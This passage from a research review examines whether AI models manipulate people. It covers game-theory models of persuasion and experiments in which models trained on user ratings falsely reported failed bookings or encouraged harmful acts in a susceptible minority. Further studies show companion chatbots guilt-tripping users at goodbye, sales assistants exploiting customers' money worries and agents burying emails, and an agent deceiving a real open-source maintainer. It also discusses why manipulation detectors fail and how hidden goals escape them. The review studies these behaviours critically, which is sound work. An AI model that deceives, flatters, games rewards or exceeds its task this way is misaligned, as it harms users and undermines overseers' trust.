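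In the standard version of their model, applied here to the investment site, each user has an ideal share of money to put in the Future Innovation Fund. It could be anything from 0% to 100%, and every figure is equally likely. The assistant knows the figure and the user doesn't. The user wants to invest exactly that share, while the assistant aims for 12 percentage points more. If the ideal share is ω, the user invests a and the bias is b, their payoffs are:

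- user: −(a − ω)²
- assistant: −(a − ω − b)²

This is called the "uniform-quadratic" case. It is uniform because every ideal share is equally likely, and quadratic because each side's loss is the square of the difference between the investment and what that side wanted.

Precise honesty isn't stable here, because if users believed whatever figure they heard, the assistant would do better by adding 12 points. If users then subtracted 12, it would do better by adding 24, and so on. But a vague message can be stable, such as telling a user only that their ideal share is "low" (below 26%) or "high" (above 26%). A user who hears "low" invests 13% and one who hears "high" invests 63%, the midpoints of the two ranges.

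The border between "low" and "high" has to be at 26%. If a user's ideal share is exactly 26%, the assistant aims for 38%, which is 25 points from both 13% and 63%, so it does equally well with either message. It does better by saying "low" when the ideal share is below the border and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. Users have no reason to respond differently either. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

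The same condition makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias. Here that is 48 points, and the ranges are 26 and 74 points wide. A larger bias therefore leaves room for fewer ranges. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the formulas behind these figures:

| Assistant's bias | Most ranges it can credibly distinguish | Borders between them |
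| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 7 | 2.3%, 8.6%, 18.9%, 33.1%, 51.4%, 73.7% |
| 4 points | 4 | 1%, 18%, 51% |
| 8 points | 3 | 1.3%, 34.7% |
| 12 points | 2 | 26% |
| 25 points or more | 1 | None, so the message is worthless |

With a bias of 12 points, users invest 50% on average, the same as if they all knew their ideal shares, so the bias moves no extra money into the fund. It only makes individual investments less accurate, which hurts the assistant as well as the users. The assistant's expected loss is more than three times what it would be if it could prove that it was telling the truth, so a speaker with a known bias can gain from being verifiably honest.

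The assistant in the earlier sections had the cruder goal of getting as much money as possible into the fund, whether or not that suited the user. A user who knew this should ignore its unsupported claims completely. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a similar case, where the speaker conveys no information because they always want the listener to take the same action.

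Users who take every figure literally are much easier to influence. If the assistant adds 12 points to each figure, capped at 100%, they invest about 61% on average instead of 50%. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) finds the same contrast in a model of social networks, where speakers exaggerate to a naive audience as far as the scale allows but can give only coarse ranges to an audience that corrects for their bias.

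Laboratory versions of these games have repeatedly found that speakers reveal more than the theory predicts, according to *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 2017 survey of experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites studies in which listeners trusted a speaker too much despite knowing the speaker's incentives, and another in which they were too cautious. Telling users about a bias may therefore protect them only partly.

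Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the speaker, giving each one the true figure, its own bias and the payoffs before it wrote a message. The models mostly reported the true figure plus their bias rather than a vague range. With a bias of 1 point, 99.5% of reports were within 0.2 points of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

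The listener in this experiment was a statistical program trained on the models' messages. It could subtract their constant exaggeration, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. A person who didn't know about the exaggeration might have accepted the inflated figure. With the program as listener, vagueness would have left the models worse off than exaggeration did, so we can't learn from this experiment what they would do when vagueness would help them.

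### How to persuade a judge who knows what you are doing

A speaker in a cheap talk game can say anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) instead considers a speaker who can't lie about the evidence but can choose what evidence to produce. It shows that such a speaker can sometimes influence even a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the speaker is doing.

In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, and by assumption she convicts.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

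If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If his investigations always reveal the truth, she convicts 30%. His best option is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | What the judge does |
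| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | Convicts all 60 |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | Acquits all 40 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. She can't do better with the evidence she has, since a defendant with an incriminating result is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor can't do better either, because if his investigation incriminated even slightly more innocent people, an incriminating result would be wrong more often than right, and she would acquit everyone.

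The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she acquitted everyone without any investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits. He gains because he loses nothing when an investigation clears a defendant, as the judge would have acquitted that person anyway. If she convicted by default, he would have no reason to investigate.

The investment site could do something similar with a quiz that tells users whether the risky fund suits them. If it suits 30% of users, the operator could design the quiz to pass all of them and three-sevenths of the rest. Half of those who passed would then be suited to the fund, so users willing to invest at even odds would follow the result even if they had read the scoring rules. Nothing in the quiz would be false or hidden, so it wouldn't count as manipulation on the hidden-influence view. It probably would on Klenk's, because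 the operator chose the scoring rules to sell the fund, not to show users whether it suits them.

This result depends on the prosecutor committing to an investigation before he knows what it will find, and being unable to change or hide the result afterwards. A quiz with published rules works roughly this way, but a chatbot usually reads about the user before deciding what to write. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore consider cheap talk the better model for AI advisers. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to get around the lack of commitment by having the persuader explain during the conversation how its information relates to the facts. But that explanation is also cheap talk unless the user can check it.

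*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a speaker can sometimes do just as well without fully committing in advance to a rule for what to reveal. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer wants it only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. A seller who revealed everything would make a sale half the time, and one who could fully commit to the best rule would make a sale two-thirds of the time. The seller in the paper also reaches two-thirds, by secretly repeating a test and showing the buyer one favourable result if there is one.

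Suppose the test passes every good product and one bad product in five, and after each test there is a 50% chance that the seller can run another. With repeats, a third of bad products eventually pass. A buyer who sees a pass and thinks there was only one test would be 83% sure that the product is good. A buyer who allows for repeats would be 75% sure, which is just enough to buy.

An assistant that can search the web is in much the same position as this seller. It could read 50 genuine reviews of a fund and link to the most flattering one. The review would be real, and that is the only part of commitment Arieli and Stewart keep, since their seller can hide results but can't invent them. If the assistant made up reviews, they would be cheap talk unless users mistook them for real ones.

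### When the listener doesn't know the goal

The listener in the cheap-talk model knows the speaker's bias, and the judge knows what the prosecutor wants and how he designed the investigation. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' fund experiment had no such knowledge about the chatbot, and tended to agree that its priority was to help them. A user in that position doesn't know how much to discount what the chatbot says.

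In the courtroom example, if the judge wrongly believes that the prosecutor is impartial and reports accurately, the prosecutor can report that every defendant is guilty. The table compares conviction rates for different shares of guilty defendants.

| Guilty defendants | Everything revealed | Best investigation, judge understands it | False reports, judge trusts them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
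| 30% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

When only 10% of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by 90 points if the judge trusts him, but by only 10 points if she understands what he is doing. Lying to a trusting judge gains him the most when the facts are weakest.

Many listeners are partly informed. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) models a listener who misjudges how often they and the speaker want the same thing. If the listener overestimates this, they are easier to persuade and do worse, because the speaker can mislead them more often. Underestimating it benefits the listener at the speaker's expense.

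Listeners may also be unsure whether a speaker is biased at all. In *Noisy talk* (2007), Blume, Board and Kawamura describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which an unbiased speaker can state low figures precisely and be believed. A speaker who wanted the figure to be high would have little reason to name a low one. On the investment site, "put only 5% in this fund" is therefore more credible than "put 60% in".

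Both theories also assume that the speaker influences people only by giving them information. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly rule out changing what an outcome is worth to the listener. A guilt trip does something close to that, because it makes choosing the steady fund feel worse without adding any facts about it. The theories are therefore useful for thinking about deception and selective evidence, but they explain little about pressure.

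Trust doesn't guarantee influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but the three groups' donations did not differ. In the rough comparison, this would make the gain from persuasion close to zero, however low the risk of detection.

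### Persuasion by offering a good deal

A capable model might rarely need to manipulate anyone. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to show them that it is in their interests, which is easiest when it is true. He expects AI systems to become superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and the system or its operator. Such a system could then be at least as persuasive as rational persuasion allows, and manipulation could only make it more so.

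A persuader who can offer only their own favours soon runs out of useful deals. Binder compares the most effective persuaders to financial market makers, who buy shares from sellers, sell them to buyers, and keep part of the difference. His main example is Lyndon Johnson in the US Senate. Seniority had left senators with committee seats that didn't match what they wanted, so Johnson treated all 203 seats as possible trades. The senators got better seats and Johnson gained influence, even though many of them disliked and distrusted him.

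Cheap talk theory supports part of this argument. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who knows how much each is worth to a buyer and wants to sell either one. The buyer has no reason to believe him if he says both are excellent. But he can credibly say which is better, because he gains equally from either sale. This raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds and leaves both sides better off. An operator that earned the same commission on both funds could let its assistant give honest advice on which to choose.

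Binder's claim that most persuasion works this way is harder to assess. Johnson is only one case, and by Binder's account he also cajoled and harassed senators, so it is unclear how much of his success came from good deals. Binder also thinks honest persuasion can be unsafe. Each person might benefit from dealing with a powerful AI system even if they would prefer that it had less power. Anyone who refused would lose the deal and barely slow the system down, because everyone else could still accept.

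The argument doesn't help when the goal really conflicts with the listener's interests. Suppose the operator earns $50 if a user chooses the risky fund, and the extra risk is as bad for her as losing $30. If the operator gave her a $40 discount on fees, both would gain. But if the risk is as bad for her as losing $80, no discount that leaves the operator a profit would make up for it. A well-informed user would refuse, so the assistant can succeed only if she misunderstands the choice or gives in to pressure.

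Even when a fair deal exists, it may not be the cheapest option. The discount costs the operator $40, whereas the guilt trip in the earlier example costs 20 cents to run and $3 in expected complaints. A capable model can also reach its goal through honest persuasion, but it might still do better by manipulating people.

### Where manipulation should matter most

These arguments lead to predictions about when manipulation should have the largest advantage over honesty.

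Manipulation may serve an agent's goal better than honesty when the facts are against the goal. An assistant promoting a fund can honestly explain why the fund suits someone, but if the fund is unsuitable, it may need to manipulate a trusting listener into a bad choice. Researchers could test this by giving a model honest and manipulative prompts, and having it promote a clearly suitable option to some participants and a clearly unsuitable one to others. The manipulative prompt should have a bigger advantage with the unsuitable option. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in efficacy between their two prompts, but this wasn't a strong test of the prediction, because either fund could have been a reasonable choice.

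Manipulation can serve an agent better than honesty when contact is brief, because a speaker who won't meet the listener again has less to lose. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) studies an expert who advises a series of people, each of whom can compare the expert's past advice with what happened. That record can give the expert a reason to be honest. Chatbot users normally can't see what a model told other people, so such records might have this effect only if a company collected and published them.

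This prediction is less certain than the one about unfavourable facts, because long contact also gives a model time to learn someone's weaknesses and earn their trust. The prediction is right if manipulation's advantage shrinks as people see the results of earlier advice. If the advantage grows over months of conversation with a companion chatbot, people are probably coming to trust the chatbot faster than they can check its advice.

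Manipulation can serve an agent's goal better than honesty when the target can't check its claims or consult anyone else. Krishna and Morgan (2018) note in *Cheap Talk* that a decision-maker can get better information from a biased expert by asking other experts as well. Wolitzky explains one way this can work. The decision-maker asks two experts and, if they disagree, does something both would dislike, so neither expert gains by being the only one to lie. Two chatbots built on the same model may not provide this protection, because they could share the same mistakes or biases.

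An experiment could give some participants a search engine or a second adviser and compare them with participants who have only the chatbot. False claims and selective evidence should lose much of their effect when people can check them, while honest arguments should lose little. Guilt trips are harder to check, because a mother can't use a search engine to find out whether she ought to feel guilty about choosing a steady fund, though a friend might be able to tell her.

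## Do models manipulate people without being told to?

In experiments, several models have manipulated real or simulated people when, as far as anyone knows, nobody had told them to. They did so after being trained on users' approval, in products that earn more when people stay, and during tasks where a person stood in the way. An incentive to manipulate people doesn't guarantee that a model will do it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

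### Training on users' approval

When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training in 2025, the model became more flattering. A few months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that training on such ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model to write more replies like the popular ones and fewer like the unpopular ones. They had it hold new conversations and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

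In one task, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down if the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another task, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, and rewarded it for agreeing. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them to do these things.

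Many real people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist, so the researchers repeated the therapy task with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to that 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else. This earned it the best score, because encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%, and encouraging no one would have lost it some approval from the 2%. The users' background descriptions helped the model tell the two groups apart by portraying the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model could also tell them apart when the descriptions didn't say this.

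Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely helped, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often worked better. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice.

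Standard tests could easily miss the problem. On benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Someone who tested it by posing as an average user would probably have found nothing wrong.

These results depend on how the simulated users rated replies, and the researchers designed those ratings. So the experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a susceptible minority if there is one, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. It also doesn't establish whether the model intended to manipulate users. When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, but Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

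In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small Llama and Qwen models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. These audiences picked whichever of two messages they preferred and, unlike those in earlier work, were not designed to favor harmful replies. Deceptive, harmful or populist content still became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

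Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but misrepresentation only rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's sales pitches. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose much more, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but in Llama's posts it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training on approval therefore seems to push models towards dishonesty fairly often, but much less strongly than it does when the audience is easy to exploit.

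Training on user feedback can also produce behaviour that is merely odd. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (2025)* describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions, which people often give at the end of a chat. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In one case it repeatedly answered gibberish with "Bye!"

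### Products that depend on engagement

Companion apps have the opposite incentive. They offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot, and most make money from advertisements, subscriptions or other purchases, so they benefit when people keep talking.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companions on six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying it was leaving. This was repeated 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of goodbyes got an emotionally manipulative reply, such as a complaint that the user was leaving too soon. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies.

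The researchers regard these replies as the apps' default behaviour, because the replies appeared after only four exchanges. But a company could have asked for the behaviour, or it could have come from training. On three of the apps, including Character.ai, the researchers also talked to popular characters picked at random. Users create many of Character.ai's characters, so some of the clinginess may come from a character's description. The contrast with Flourish fits the idea that business incentives matter, but Flourish is only one app.

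De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a similar reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

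| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in role-play) and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
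| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline result is that manipulative goodbyes raise engagement by up to 14 times. The figure is that large partly because people who got a polite farewell sent almost nothing afterward. The extra time was at most about 80 seconds, and a companion that says it has one more thing to tell the user naturally prompts the reply "What is it?"

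Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. People didn't stay because they enjoyed the conversation. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Guilt made no measurable difference, though people may feel little guilt towards a chatbot they started using 15 minutes earlier.

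The hint kept people longest without making them measurably more likely to say they would quit the app. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but *AI Watchdog (2026)* cites earlier findings that people who recognise manipulative design still report that it influences them.

A company that tests for engagement might therefore keep such a tactic without anyone planning it. *CharacterFlywheel (2026)* describes how developers improved a social chatbot over 15 versions, comparing new versions with the current one in week-long trials on real users. One version raised a measure of active users' engagement by 18.2%. Another scored unusually well with the model that predicted users' preferences, but engagement fell by 2.9%.

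None of this shows that the chatbot manipulated anyone, since a chatbot can also become more engaging by being funnier or better informed. But the main measures the developers list for its replies, such as length, emoji use and preachiness, wouldn't detect manipulation. Short trials would also miss slow effects. For example, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports a pattern in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

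General-purpose chatbots can show similar behaviour. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and used three of those models to check all the replies for six "dark patterns". On average, 48% of replies contained the pattern the prompt was testing for, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The figure was 77% for prompts about user retention, which means attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user, often by misrepresenting what a chatbot is.

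*AI Watchdog* cites DarkBench as evidence that such behaviour is common. But Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to bring out these patterns, so the 48% measures how easily the patterns can be elicited, not how often they occur with ordinary users. One of the six patterns is a willingness to produce harmful content on request, which needn't involve manipulating the user. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

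### Assistants with something to sell

In a newer study, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told models what to sell but didn't tell them to take advantage of anyone. This setup falls between an explicit order to manipulate and no instruction at all.

Researchers gave 15 models 540 everyday choices, each with two options. In one, an airline customer could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, one model recommended the refund all 20 times. The researchers then added an instruction to the system prompt to get the customer to take the voucher. When the customer said money was extremely tight, the model gave this as a reason to take the voucher, although the refund was worth nearly three times as much.

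Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option they had been against, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money worries to do it. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues sent each message in two versions, one saying money was tight and the other saying it was no problem. For each version, they measured how much a sales goal increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation as pressure. Across nine open models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money. For the newest Gemini model, it was 21.6 points larger.

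Two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4 mini pushed it in 31.3%, but the goal led it to use money as a lever less with poorer customers than with financially comfortable ones. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to be selling. So a model can have a sales goal without targeting vulnerable people, although the study doesn't show what made these two different.

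The customers were imaginary and each conversation was a single message and reply, so the results describe only what the models wrote. They are consistent with Akbulut and colleagues' finding that 8.8% of replies contained manipulative cues when a prompt gave only a goal.

### Models pursuing a task

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, give reasons to doubt that a single test can show developers which models are more manipulative. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six simulated environments, where the other parties were language models or scripts.

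Within each environment, they varied the instructions, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, and the incentive for succeeding, from none to high. They also varied the "difficulty", which was roughly how much manipulation would help. In an easy case, the model could succeed honestly.

| Environment | What the model does | What the researchers measured | What mattered most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
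| Debate | Argues for a false claim | Whether three AI jurors moved towards it | How far the jurors already disagreed |
| Sales | Answers a buyer's questions about a product | False or misleading answers | How bad the product was |
| Committee | Rates job candidates while secretly tied to one | Extra points for that candidate | The quality of the candidates |
| Bargaining | States how much it values a shared resource | Exaggeration of more than 10% | The penalty for exaggerating |
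| Village Commons | Decides how much to give to a common pool | The share it kept for itself | The instructions |
| Inbox Triage | Sorts email under pressure to bury one topic | How much more often it buried messages on that topic | The instructions |

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each of the first five environments by how much they manipulated when they had permission. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.055. The correlation between Debate and Sales was −0.54, and the most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales.

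With only six models, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation of 0.4 or more in either direction, so the correlation between any one pair of environments is weak evidence. The average over ten pairs is more reliable. But the environments also measure different things. Debate measures whether the jurors were convinced, which is closer to efficacy than to propensity. In Village Commons, a model can keep all its tokens without misleading anyone. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the measures, and tests that all counted false statements might rank the models more consistently.

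In Debate, Sales and Committee, where the model could misrepresent facts or judgments, difficulty had the most effect on manipulation. Sellers gave more misleading answers when the product was defective and an honest answer would have ruined the sale. This fits the prediction that manipulation is most useful when the facts are against the goal.

In the other three environments, the model could misrepresent its intentions or act against someone's interests, and instructions or penalties affected its behavior most. In Bargaining, a model that overstated how much it valued the resource got a larger share but could face a fine. When the fine was high enough that lying never benefited the model, five of the six models almost stopped lying. All five were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Llama 3.3 70B, the only non-reasoning model, lied about as often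 as before.

Those five models behaved as the earlier comparison of gains and losses would predict, but only when the penalty changed their payoff. In four environments, including Sales and Inbox Triage, the prompt only restated or emphasised the model's objective, which had little effect. Adding "you will be graded on honesty" to a system prompt may therefore achieve less than a company expects, although the experiment didn't test that exact wording.

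Zaman and colleagues added Inbox Triage to test their explanation, and wrote down their predictions before running it. An assistant sorted a manager's email under a prompt saying that messages on one topic, such as billing complaints, counted against its performance. As predicted, the instructions mattered much more than the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried the complaints, even when it was allowed to. Llama buried them more often than other messages, even when told never to let the topic affect its decisions. The correct prediction is encouraging, but the study still has only six environments, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for that (p = 0.106).

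A similar incident involved real people in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and tried to win over a maintainer with deception and social pressure. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

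Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. AISI believes it was trying to complete the challenge. Mistakes in some prompts made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, which may have encouraged drastic methods. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, agents took a total of 19 actions of this kind against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

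Ten in 122 is about 8%, but that is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the institute had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and given the agents open internet access. It is also unclear whether the agent understood that the maintainer was a real person and not part of the test. Even so, this is better evidence of manipulation in pursuit of a task than the matplotlib episode, where a human may have directed the attack, because the institute set the task itself and could read the runs afterwards.

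### Why rates are hard to measure

Finding an example of manipulation is much easier than measuring how common it is. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) list ten kinds of "hidden intention", including emotional manipulation, commercial manipulation and false claims of expertise. They wrote five prompts likely to bring out each kind and tried them on three publicly available models. Every model produced at least one example of every kind it was tested for.

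The researchers present this as proof that the behaviour exists and make no claim about how often it occurs. Some of their labels are also debatable. When Grok 3 mocks a user for ordering a family-size pizza, they label the reply emotional manipulation, but it could simply be rude.

Estimating how often models manipulate people without being told to means checking many ordinary conversations, which requires automatic detectors. Srivastav and colleagues tested several on 4,000 prompts, using replies in which any hidden intention was deliberately made obvious. Simple text classifiers often failed when the topic changed, and flagged harmless replies that used similar words. Language models acting as judges also did badly under realistic conditions, and larger models and reasoning models didn't solve the problem.

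Much of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative. A detector catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on only 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations:

- 100 are manipulative, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are not, and the detector flags 999 of them.

Of the 1,089 alarms, only 90 are right, or about 8%. The same detector looks far better when manipulation is common:

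| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

A detector can therefore do well on a test set in which half the examples are manipulative and still be almost useless on real conversations. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is manipulative, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be right.

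Counting every alarm as manipulation would also give a rate of 1.1% of conversations, about 11 times the true rate. Researchers can correct for this if they know exactly how often the detector is wrong. But if they believe the false alarm rate is 1% and it is really 1.1%, their corrected estimate will be about 0.2%, twice the true figure. They are unlikely to know the false alarm rate that precisely when people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

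One way to reduce the problem is to check conversations where manipulation is more likely. If 1 in 50 conversations with distressed customers were manipulative, about 65% of the alarms in those conversations would be correct. But detectors may also be weakest there. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to recognise replies that exploit what a customer has disclosed. On the open models, the detectors missed 15% to 29% of such replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% for other customers. This may be because kind replies to someone in distress also mention the distress, so they share many words with exploitative ones.

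Even when a detector correctly flags a reply, the flag doesn't show whether anyone gave the model a goal. Models sometimes push an option without being told to. Jiang and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish these replies from ones where the operator had told the model to pursue a goal secretly. Detectors trained only on examples of openly pursued goals did little better than guessing. Two human annotators who judged 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the detectors on examples of hidden goals helped considerably, but they did worse again when the model hid its goal in a way that wasn't in their training examples. The researchers suggest that platforms could instead require companies to register their assistants' commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

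## Can a model with a hidden objective steer people's decisions?

A model with a hidden objective can steer people's decisions, at least in experiments. Several teams have given a chatbot an objective, kept it secret from the people asking for advice, and found that those people's choices shifted towards it, in some cases to an option that was plainly worse for them. It is harder to establish how much of this shift came from manipulation, because a chatbot with a secret objective can also persuade people with good arguments.

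### Bad purchases and bad coping strategies

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine three situations and weigh up what to do in each. About half got financial decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker on a fixed budget, and the rest got emotional ones, such as handling a conflict with a close friend.

Each situation came with one good option and three bad ones. The bad products were one available only for pre-order, with few or no reviews, one that cost more than the budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. In the emotional situations, the good option was to deal with the problem constructively, and the bad ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

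People rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the model:

- **Neutral:** the prompt told the model to give unbiased help that served the user.
- **Hidden objective:** the prompt offered the model 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the good one.
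- **Hidden objective with tactics:** the prompt had the same points and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, urgency and guilt trips.

| Version | Financial: switched to a bad option | Financial: switched to the good option | Emotional: switched to a bad option | Emotional: switched to the good option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
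| Hidden objective with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(For bad financial choices, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% with the neutral version and 62.3% with the hidden objective. The figures in the table come from the results section and match the effect size reported there.)

The hidden objective made a large difference, and the list of tactics added nothing to it. The list also gave no consistent advantage in people's ratings of the options. In financial situations, the promoted option gained more when the model had the list (0.68 standard deviations over the neutral group, against 0.48 without it). In emotional situations, it gained less (0.34 against 0.56).

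Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people, without sophisticated tactics. But even the model without the list of tactics was prompted to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related weaknesses before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o had also learned about tactics such as guilt trips in training. The experiment therefore shows that a list of tactics adds little for a model that is already looking for weaknesses. No version had to promote the bad option honestly, so the experiment didn't measure how much manipulation adds to honest persuasion.

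That missing version would have been a good test of the prediction that manipulation has its biggest advantage when the facts are against the goal, because the promoted product was, by design, a poor fit for the user's stated needs.

Participants in both groups talked to a model, so having a conversation can't by itself explain the difference between them. But the neutral model was meant to help, so the gap of 33 percentage points in bad financial choices combines the harm from one model with the help from the other. Even with the neutral model, more than a quarter of financial decisions moved to a bad option, which suggests that it wasn't very helpful or that some of the bad options looked attractive.

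The researchers also argue that people are more susceptible in financial decisions than in emotional ones, because across all three versions 49.4% of financial decisions and 32.2% of emotional ones moved to a bad option. But most of that difference existed without any hidden objective. Compared with the neutral version, the hidden objective added 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones. It may be easier to choose badly between unbranded fitness trackers than between ways of treating a friend.

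Each group had only about 40 people, though each person made three decisions. Nobody spent any money, and the problems belonged to imaginary people. The researchers also decided which options were harmful, and that judgment is easier to defend when the option is a product that may not exist than when it is venting about a friend. People with lower self-esteem made worse financial choices, but the study had so few participants and compared so many traits that this result needs to be replicated.

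### Gemini on policy, money and health

Akbulut and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 10,101 participants across nine experiments. These covered three topics in the UK, the US and India, and included the fund experiment described earlier.

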